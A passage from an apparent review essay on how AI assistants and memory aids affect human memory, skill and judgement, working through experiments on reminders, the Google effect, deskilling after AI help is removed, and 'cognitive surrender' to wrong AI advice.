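The benefits look larger for people with a brain injury or another cause of memory difficulties. *AppReminders* cites a meta-analysis by Jamieson and colleagues that compared prompting devices with usual care or a paper diary. The devices improved memory performance by 1.27 standard deviations, which would put the average user ahead of about 90% of the comparison group, but this estimate comes from only 147 people. *Metamemory* summarises a study of Alzheimer's disease in which 22 people used either a smartphone calendar or a paper one. The smartphone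 group forgot fewer events.

In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022), Michael Scullin and colleagues trained 52 older adults with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to use their phones as a memory aid. Half used a reminder app and half a voice recorder. After four weeks, participants reported far fewer problems remembering what they intended to do. Since both groups had an aid, we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the phones and how much from the researchers' attention. On assigned tasks, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days, participants succeeded about half the time. The reminder app group did better in the first week and the recorder group in the fourth. So people with cognitive impairment can learn to use these tools, but this success rate would be worrying for tasks such as taking medicine.

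A much bigger trial had more modest results. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers in Spain and Sweden for 18 months. About half got a tablet app with memory games and reminders for medicines and health appointments, and the rest got standard care. The app group rated slightly higher on quality of life, by 0.75 points on a scale built from 13 items scored 1 to 4. The difference in how reliably the two groups took their medicines was not statistically significant.

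This is disappointing for an app designed mainly to give reminders, but the trial only admitted people who could already manage their medicines, so they had little room to improve. About 40% of participants also dropped out. An assistant like Anna's might do more for someone who is missing doses, provided they keep using it.

### What saving does to memory

Reminders help people act at the right time. Notes mostly store facts, and one worry is that people don't learn what they write down. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff tested this in three experiments with 172 people each (*Consequences of cognitive offloading*, 2021).

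In the first, students copied patterns of 12 pictures, such as clothes or kitchen tools, from one window on a tablet to another. They could see only one window at a time. A student could memorise several pictures before switching, or rely less on memory and look back more often. To discourage looking back, the researchers made half of the students wait two seconds each time they reopened the original.

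Students who could look back at once did so 3.6 times per pattern, compared with 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They also finished faster than the others, in 49 seconds against 55 (not counting the waits), and made no more mistakes than they did. In a surprise test afterwards, everyone had to rebuild the patterns from memory. The students who could look back at once put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

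The second experiment used eight pictures per pattern, and the researchers warned half the students about the test. This table gives the average number of pictures each group later put in the right place.

| | No warning | Warned about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Could look back at once | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Had to wait two seconds | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The warning and the wait each added about one picture. Warned students looked back less, which accounts for much of their improvement.

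In the third experiment, some students had to offload as much as possible. Those who knew about the test almost completely avoided the loss. This suggests that people learn less with an aid because they stop trying to learn, and that they can still learn if they try. But a conference abstract, *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task*, reports that people remembered pictures less accurately if they had set reminders for them, whether or not they expected a test.

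For much of personal organisation, none of this is a real loss, since Anna can look up the time of her appointment. But if she wants to remember why the dentist recommended a crown, because she will have to discuss it at the appointment, she should go over the reasons herself when she files the letter instead of leaving the whole job to the assistant.

#### Room for something else

Saving a file can also help people remember other material. In 2015, Storm and Sean Stone had people study a file of ten words and then a second file of ten. Some participants knew that the computer had saved the first file and that they could reread it before being tested on it. These participants remembered more words from the second file than people who had to keep the first in their heads, as Fellers recounts. Storm and Stone proposed that the first list, once saved, no longer interfered with memory for the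 second.

Two further experiments support that explanation. The benefit disappeared when the computer didn't save files reliably, presumably because people kept trying to remember the words. It also disappeared when the first list had only two words, which would hardly interfere. Runge and colleagues later replicated the main result and found that people also did better at mathematics problems after saving a list.

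Grinschgl's result is compatible with Storm and Stone's. People remember less of what they hand over, and they may remember more of what comes next. Anna could benefit if she forgets her errands but remembers the conversation she is having. We don't know how much she would benefit. As far as Fellers could find, nobody had compared people who saved the first list with people who never had one, so saving a list may remove nearly all of the burden of remembering it or only a little.

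Intentions may also behave differently from lists of words. In Fellers's experiments, a reminder for one cue didn't help people notice the other, and in the second published experiment people noticed the other cue less often. In 2023, however, Dupont and colleagues used a version of the circle task and found that when people offloaded the valuable circles, they remembered more of the less valuable ones. The common promise that a second brain frees the mind for better things therefore has some experimental support, but mostly for tasks done straight after saving something. No experiment here tested whether the freed capacity goes into anything people consider worthwhile.

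### Lists that someone has changed

Storm and Stone's participants benefited only when they could trust the saved file. The same trust makes people easy to mislead. Evan Risko and colleagues asked participants to save lists, and the researchers secretly added items before handing the lists back. The participants often failed to notice, and many remembered the added items as part of the original list.

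This isn't surprising if people try less hard to remember what they save, because they then have little to compare the list with. It also means that reading through one's notes is a weaker check than it seems. If Anna finds "call the insurance company" on her list, an entry she didn't write, she may well think it is hers and even remember writing it.

The experimenters altered the lists on purpose, but an AI second brain can introduce errors by accident when it rewrites its notes. Anna would probably notice an entry about a wedding she had never heard of, but an ordinary errand or a slightly different date would be harder to spot. People are also less likely to notice changes to a list of unconnected items than to facts they care about, so the experiments may exaggerate the risk for the most important entries. A record of changes, such as the running log in Karpathy's wiki, would help as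 long as the owner reads it or the software shows which entries it wrote itself.

### The Google effect

The best-known claim about memory and technology is that people don't bother to remember what they can look up. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported this "Google effect" in 2011. In one of their four experiments, people read trivia statements and remembered fewer of them if they believed they could look them up later. Explicitly telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. When the computer saved each statement in a named folder, people were better at recalling the folder than the statement. Wegner saw this as transactive memory with a computer in place of a partner.

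In another, less direct experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which various words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of computer words such as "Google". The researchers took this as a sign that people were already thinking of looking up the answer.

The effect has a poor reputation among researchers because of failed replications. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Sparrow's was among those that failed. A 2020 attempt that followed advice on method from Sparrow's team also found no conclusive evidence. Margondai and colleagues therefore cite the 2011 paper only as part of the subject's history. That seems too harsh, because both attempts repeated the colour-naming experiment. They cast doubt on whether hard questions make people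 think of computers, but didn't test memory for saved statements.

People do seem to remember less of what experience has taught them they can find again. Schooler and Storm reproduced the memory result, but only when participants had already seen that saved information would still be there later. This fits Storm and Stone's finding that an unreliable computer brings no benefit. A 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies by Gong and Yang also supports the effect overall. They found it stronger in people who use the internet a lot and weaker in people who already know a lot.

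An AI assistant changes what people have to remember. People who file things in folders at least know where a thing is, and they can browse if a search fails. With an assistant, they always look in the same place. This is convenient, but if the assistant misses a letter from the dentist, someone who relies on it may have no idea where else to look.

Search may also distort people's judgement of what they know. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found in nine experiments that people who searched online came to overestimate their own knowledge. The searchers seemed to mistake access to information for their own understanding. Storm and colleagues later showed that people who used the internet to answer one question were more likely to use it for the next, even when the next was easy.

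This error is the opposite of the one in the circle task, where most people underrated their memory. The same person could make both. Anna might set a reminder she doesn't need for Thursday's budget meeting, then read her assistant's summary of the budget and go in thinking she understands it. The unnecessary reminder takes only a moment, but her misplaced confidence could do more harm, since she won't prepare for questions she believes she can answer. This example is an extrapolation because Fisher's experiments used web search, but an assistant that gives a finished answer leaves the user even less chance to discover what they don't understand.

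### Navigation and ageing

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens over years. The long-term observations come from other technologies, and they seem to disagree. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and that heavier use was associated with a steeper decline over three years. In 2025, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

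Neither result shows by itself that technology caused the difference. People's abilities may instead have affected their use of technology, which is called reverse causation. People whose sense of direction is getting worse have more reason to use navigation, which makes the technology look harmful. People in the early stages of dementia often find a new phone confusing and give it up, so those who still use one are healthier to begin with, which makes the technology look protective.

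An invented example shows how strong the second process can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 older people are in an early, undiagnosed decline, and that smartphones have no effect on the brain. If 70% of the healthy people use a smartphone but only 40% of those in decline do, then 80 of the 640 users are in decline, compared with 120 of the 360 non-users. When doctors later diagnose everyone in decline, the rate is 12.5% among users and 33% among non-users, so smartphones would appear to cut the risk by more than half.

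Following people over time, as Dahmani and Bohbot did, helps somewhat because it shows where each person started. It doesn't settle whether using navigation causes a decline, since the decline may have begun before the first test and led people to use navigation more. The ageing studies are also hard to interpret because wealthier and better-educated people tend both to own more devices and to stay healthier.

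Random assignment avoids these problems because chance decides who gets the technology. In the trial by Ghani and colleagues, the app and control groups' scores on a standard test of cognitive function did not differ significantly after 18 months. This is modest evidence against both a large protective effect and rapid harm, at least for a simple reminder app in people who already had mild impairment.

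Both long-term findings could be causal without contradicting each other. Dahmani and Bohbot measured one skill that navigation aids replace, while Benge and Scullin looked at general impairment. A person could get worse at finding her way and still keep a sharper mind overall by staying in touch with friends and managing her own affairs online. Similarly, an AI second brain could weaken Anna's planning while helping her stay independent for longer. We can't judge how likely that is from the older technologies, because computer users in the studies that Benge and Scullin combined usually had to do the thinking themselves, whereas an agent can do much of Anna's thinking for her.

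## Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it

Researchers study what happens when an AI does the thinking by randomly assigning people to practise a task with an AI assistant or on their own. They then test everyone without the assistant. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' scores probably comes from how they practised.

The final scores estimate two quantities in the earlier rule for handing over a task. The control group shows how well people do alone if they keep practising (p), and the AI group shows how well they do alone after practising less (d). A gap between the groups doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost a skill. If Anna plans a week as well as she did in January, but a friend who kept practising has improved, the friend will do better on the test.

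### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on correct answers.

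The table shows how people did on the final problems, as averages in each group.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because the exclusions were uneven. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group but few from the AI group.

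Excluding these people could explain nearly the whole gap between the groups. If they would have solved 10% of the final problems, including them would lower the control group's average to 57% and the AI group's to 56%.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions it had already seen, so that both groups would have something removed from the screen before the test. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points but remained statistically significant. With three test problems each, that is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

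The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.24), so that experiment doesn't confirm that AI makes people give up more easily. The difference was significant in the third experiment, but that one was much smaller. In it, people answered five questions about short texts with the assistant and three without it.

In all three experiments, the extra skips add up to about half of the gap in solved problems, so as much as half of the apparent loss could be unwillingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They didn't test this explanation, or whether the effect lasted until the next day. The participants also lost nothing by skipping, whereas Anna would have a good reason to make an effort if her assistant failed on the morning of her visa interview.

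#### Asking for answers or hints

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted answers may have been less able or less interested to begin with, so the difference doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people.

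Such differences can matter a lot. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant had practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems against the control group's 77%, a gap the assistant can't have caused. All the groups had similar scores on the first three problems, but three easy fraction problems are a crude measure of ability and a poor one of motivation.

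A later experiment gives a different reason to think that how people get answers matters. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also used fractions, but their assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the complete answer. Participants knew in advance that they would take a test without it. Fewer than 40% ever asked for a complete answer. On the test, people who had practised with the assistant solved 62% of the problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

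### Programmers and essay writers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. On a quiz afterwards, those who had worked with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group also saved little time, taking about 23 minutes against 25. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. People who rely on an assistant need this skill to catch its mistakes.

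Developers who delegated the most had the lowest scores, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the study shows causation only for the average effect of AI, because the developers chose how to use it. The study is also more relevant to learners than to experts. Tom Smykowski argues in a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026) that it shows how AI affects "learning things that are new to you". Anna has years of experience planning weeks, so she is more like a developer using a library she already knows.

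Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is better known but provides weaker evidence. In the study, 54 people wrote essays over three sessions, each using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also had the most trouble quoting from essays they had just written. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their connectivity was lower than that of people who had written unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

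Only 18 people took part in that fourth session, too few for a firm conclusion. The ChatGPT users were also writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the comparison group had already written several, so practice may explain some of the difference.

The brain measures are also hard to interpret. If ChatGPT does part of the work, we should expect less brain activity related to writing, just as someone who takes the lift uses their leg muscles less. Lower activity doesn't show that the brain has become worse at anything, and stronger connectivity isn't always better. EEG allows many comparisons across electrode pairs and frequencies, so chance findings are a particular worry in a small sample. The difficulty with quoting is easier to interpret, and fits the earlier finding that people remember less of what they hand over.

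#### When AI helps people learn

Writing with AI can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. They were also more likely to break the test rules, which could account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the group that had been allowed AI was still 3.9 points ahead, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068).

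The setting helps explain why the result differs from that of Liu and colleagues. These students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and their pay depended on it. Both groups spent about the same total time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. With fractions, by contrast, working out the answer is the practice, so an assistant that supplies the answer removes most of the practice.

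Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments, in which AI improved learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average. Some of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate how much ordinary chatbots help. The result is still good evidence against a general claim that using AI makes people learn less.

An experiment closer to office work, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), asked people to write an email about a business problem, some of them with AI. Everyone then explained the problem's cause, without AI, to a boss who hadn't yet read the email. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education kept some of the improvement from using AI. Anna would face a similar test if a colleague asked her about a briefing her assistant had prepared.

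### Trials lasting weeks or months

The loss that Liu and colleagues found after about 15 minutes might disappear overnight or might build up with daily use. Researchers are beginning to address this in longer studies, mostly with students.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had roughly 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4 or without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access did 48% better than those without AI during practice, but 17% worse on an exam where no one could use it. A version of the assistant that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions largely prevented the loss. Because the researchers assigned the hints, this study is much stronger evidence for their benefit than Liu and colleagues' study, in which participants chose how to use the AI.

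André Barcaui tested memory after a longer gap. Some students studied new material with ChatGPT and others used traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group remembered less, according to Dolan (2026).

Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues ran a 12-week trial with more than 200 members of chess clubs. According to *Research platform overview*, everyone trained on the same app, which gave automatic tips, but one group could also ask for help whenever they liked. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group improved by 30%, while the group with only automatic tips improved by 64%. The trial shows that players improved less when they could also get help on demand, but not whether either group would have learned more without AI.

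According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players with help on demand knew they were relying on it too much, but they used it more and more. Judging themselves accurately was not enough to change what they did, and the same was true in Engeler and Gilbert's reminder experiment.

The longest study covers 30 months and 26,811 secondary students in China. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that after students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The fall in exam scores was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users did as well on exams as non-users if they spent as long on homework. The students chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the results fit the pattern in the experiments, where AI does most harm to learning when it replaces time people would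 have spent practising.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Most of these studies show people failing to learn something new. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors at four centres in Poland lost a skill they already had. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After several months of using AI for some colonoscopies, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

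With a drop of that size, doctors would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. For example, the doctors may have been busier or their patients healthier.

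The result is a reason to take deskilling seriously even in experts, but AI help doesn't always make experts worse. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not improve. A colonoscopy also depends on constant visual attention, and the doctors may have become less attentive once they were used to software that monitored the screen with them. Planning a week doesn't require that kind of vigilance, although noticing that two commitments clash may come closer.

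### Two remedies and what they cost

If the harm comes from handing over the part of a task that people need to practise, an assistant could try to make them more selective about what they delegate. Two experiments published in 2026 tested ways to do this without restricting what the AI can do.

#### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues' experiment with 704 British adults mainly tested such feedback. After each fraction problem, some participants read a short message about how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what this meant for their practice. The message also included a suggestion of something to notice about their own understanding next time, but no advice on how much help to ask for.

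The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). The changes look smaller as percentages. People with an ordinary assistant asked for the answer to 18% of the practice problems and then solved 62% of the test problems. Those who also got feedback asked for the answer to 13% and solved 67%. People who had never had AI solved 65%, so the feedback seems to have made up for the assistant's possible harm without giving people a clear advantage over practising alone.

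Both effects were only just significant (p = 0.026 and 0.030) in tests for a change in the expected direction only. They would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold in tests for a change in either direction, so another team should repeat the experiment before designers rely on its results.

Maier and colleagues also gave people fewer points for correct answers they got from the assistant. This made people use it less, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. People who received only feedback also reported less mental effort than those under the points scheme. The main drawback of feedback is that people have to read a message after every problem, which would soon annoy someone who sends an assistant dozens of small requests a day. Maier and colleagues accept that a complete answer is appropriate when the user just wants an email drafted or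 data sorted.

#### Planning before delegating

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 knowledge workers to write two business briefs with AI. Before the first brief, half of them had to fill in panels that the AI generated for the task. They specified the message, the reader and the result they wanted, then chose how to divide up the work. The AI wrote a draft only after they had done this. The others used an ordinary chat window beside the document.

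An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, scored the briefs from 1 to 4. Those written with the planning panels scored 0.09 points higher, a small effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters saw a larger difference of 0.44 points, but they read only a fifth of the briefs. Nobody had the panels for the second brief, but the people who had used them before still scored 0.07 points higher. They also gave the AI clearer instructions.

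People who used the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. They also rated the mental load higher (4.7 against 4.0 out of 10), felt less in control and found the AI less helpful. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would probably remove the panels, even though they improved the work.

Three days later, 65% of the people who had used the panels could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. This suggests that planning kept them more involved, but almost half of the participants didn't answer the follow-up survey, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Naming a topic is also an easy test. For the second brief, Kewenig and colleagues removed the panels but left the AI in place, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people became better at working alone.

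It would make sense for Anna to spend 12 extra minutes before she hands over the planning of a house move, where a misunderstanding could be expensive, but not before she asks for a dentist's appointment. An assistant could ask her what matters most this week before it proposes a schedule, and skip the question for routine errands.

### What carries over to personal organisation

If an agent plans Anna's week every Sunday, she gets less practice at planning. She might get worse at estimating how long her work takes or at noticing that she has promised two things for the same afternoon, and she might give up sooner when she has to plan alone. These are plausible parallels to the experiments, but planning a week differs from solving fractions or writing essays. Fraction problems have one right answer, which the participants saw straight away. Anna may not find out until Thursday that her plan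 was bad, and even then she may not know whether a different one would have been better.

The experiments also provide little evidence about prospective memory, because nobody in them had to remember to do anything later. The studies of reminders are better evidence of whether Anna will forget her appointments.

A test without the assistant also measures only one side of the balance. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, AI improved results by 48% while students had it and reduced them by 17% when they didn't. If a personal assistant had the same effects on how many commitments Anna keeps, we could find the share of time without it, r, at which she would break even:

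(1 − r) × 48 = r × 17

This gives r = 0.74. Leaving aside other drawbacks, Anna would be better off with the assistant unless it was unavailable about three-quarters of the time. The figure is only an illustration, and it would change if the loss grew over the years or if she also needed the skill to check the assistant's plans. Students differ from Anna because they practise in order to learn the skill.

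### A trial of planning and prospective memory

A direct test would follow people who organise their own lives for three months. Researchers could randomly assign them to one of three arrangements:

- An agent plans the week and sets reminders without being asked.
- The same agent waits until the user has drafted a plan, then checks it and suggests changes.
- The user has an ordinary calendar and sets their own reminders.

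Everyone would spend the first and last weeks without these aids. In both weeks, the researchers would ask them to do two small tasks each day, such as sending a message at 4 p.m. or reporting the price the next time they buy milk. The first tests whether they remember to do something at a set time, and the second whether they remember to do it when a particular event happens. A staff member would separately make sure that nobody missed a medical appointment or a dose of medicine.

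For planning, each participant would get a list of about 15 invented commitments with deadlines, travel times and a few hidden clashes, and turn it into a workable week. The researchers would count the remaining clashes and record whether people give up. Participants would also estimate how long their own tasks for the week will take, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the actual times. The lists would differ between the two weeks so that nobody could reuse an old plan.

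The researchers should also run the same tests while people have their assigned aids, because doing worse without an aid may be acceptable if the aid helps enough. They could tell half of each group a few days ahead that the final week will be without aids. If only the people without notice do badly, the problem is mainly that they had nothing prepared, which they could fix with a printed calendar. Daily scores would show whether people recover within the week, as we would expect if Gilbert is right that technology mostly changes incentives.

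Such a trial would need about 270 people in each group, or roughly 1,000 in total if a fifth drop out, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points in the small daily tasks. That difference is about the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and the calculation assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers should also try to test people who stop using their assigned aid, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise the trial could repeat the mistake of the first fractions experiment, for instance if the people who struggle most with an ordinary calendar leave first.

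## Judgement under AI advice: experiments and conversation records

Taking an assistant away shows what people can still do alone. But Anna will usually have hers, so it matters just as much whether she notices when its advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI that is sometimes or always wrong. They mostly used puzzles and trivia, which have right answers. Many questions people bring to a personal assistant have no right answer, and the best evidence on those comes from studies of AI flattery and records of real conversations.

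### Tri-System Theory

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) adds System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. This reasoning can feed into the person's own thinking or replace it.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive offloading" more narrowly than most psychologists do. They mean handing over part of the work while continuing to think about the problem, such as using a calculator for one step. They contrast this with cognitive surrender, where a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Nave explains in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a person who surrenders takes on the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Anna is offloading in this narrow sense if she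 asks for next week's deadlines and plans around them, but she may have surrendered if she asks what to do next week and simply does it.

Their three experiments and a small online repeat of the first had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

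In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 15 points less.

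In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who consulted the AI at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants chose how often to consult the AI, so these figures partly reflect the kind of people who used it at least twice.

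The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

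### What the acceptance rates measure

News reports give two figures for how often people accepted wrong AI answers, and both are correct. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2%, which combines all three experiments. Dolan's (2026) *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* quotes Shaw's figure of about 80%, which comes from the first experiment alone (79.8%). Across all three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

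Both figures cover only puzzles where the participant had opened the chat and the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where the AI would give a wrong answer, so they followed the AI on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Even this overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of on their own. Someone who first thought "10 cents", opened the chat and read "10 cents" would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. If ChatGPT affected only people who opened the chat, its wrong answers reduced their correct solutions by about 27 per 100 puzzles (14.3 divided by 0.528). That is a large effect, but only about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

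Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's final answers and didn't measure how hard anyone had thought. A participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, while one who copied a correct answer without thinking would not appear in either figure. The experiments show that wrong advice misleads many people, but they are weaker evidence that those people had stopped thinking.

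### When it pays to defer

An obvious objection is that following an AI is reasonable if it is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept this, and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their results allow a rough test. If a is the share of questions the AI gets right, having access to it changes a person's accuracy, in percentage points, by

25a − 15(1 − a)

This is positive when a is greater than 15/40, or 37.5%. The AI in the experiments was right half the time, so by this formula it raised accuracy by 5 points, even though the researchers designed it to mislead people. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the gain would be 23 points.

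The result depends on how well people do alone. This table repeats the calculation with unrounded figures for three groups.

| Group | Solved without AI (%) | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) | Break-even AI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53 |

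Pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also needed a more accurate AI to benefit from it. They were much better at solving the puzzles alone than people without pay and feedback, so they had less to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad. With an AI that was right half the time, they solved 63% of the puzzles, about the same as without it. The third experiment tested each person without AI on only one puzzle, so its estimates of how accurate an AI must be to help are approximate.

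All of these effects come from having access to the AI, which people consulted on only about half of the puzzles. They would probably consult a more reliable one more often, which would increase both the gain and the loss. The objection is still sound for questions like these, because current assistants get simple puzzles right far more than half the time. It is less convincing when Anna knows more than the assistant, as she usually does about what she wants.

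### What the average hides

The break-even calculation treats every question as equally important. Suppose Anna asks for advice on 100 decisions. The assistant is right about 95 routine ones and wrong about five unusual ones because those five depend on information it doesn't have. If the effects from the first experiment held, she would get about 24 more routine decisions right (95 × 0.25) and 0.75 fewer unusual ones right (5 × 0.15).

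She comes out ahead unless an unusual decision matters more than about 32 times as much as a routine one. It easily could if the routine decisions are about which email to answer first and the unusual one is about whether to move closer to an ill parent. As with the visa interview earlier, this can't be seen from the assistant's overall success rate.

Anna could protect herself by thinking harder about the unusual decisions, but she may not feel she needs to. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Some of this increase was justified, because the share of puzzles they solved also rose by about 5 percentage points. But their confidence didn't fall significantly when the AI gave them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about equally confident whether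 the AI had been right or wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test or said they enjoyed thinking hard solved more puzzles correctly when the AI was wrong. In the survey of 45 everyday tasks, trust was also the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate, so the people who delegate most to personal agents may be the least likely to catch the agents' mistakes.

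### Advice that is always wrong

Two later projects by other teams used different tasks and got broadly similar results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because AI models rarely get them right. The model they used was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

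In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. A later experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, AI access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This only partly works, because participants didn't know that the AI was bad at these questions. Some of them gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. On those terms, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI access were 74% confident on average, which was far too high, but answering was a reasonable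 bet given that confidence.

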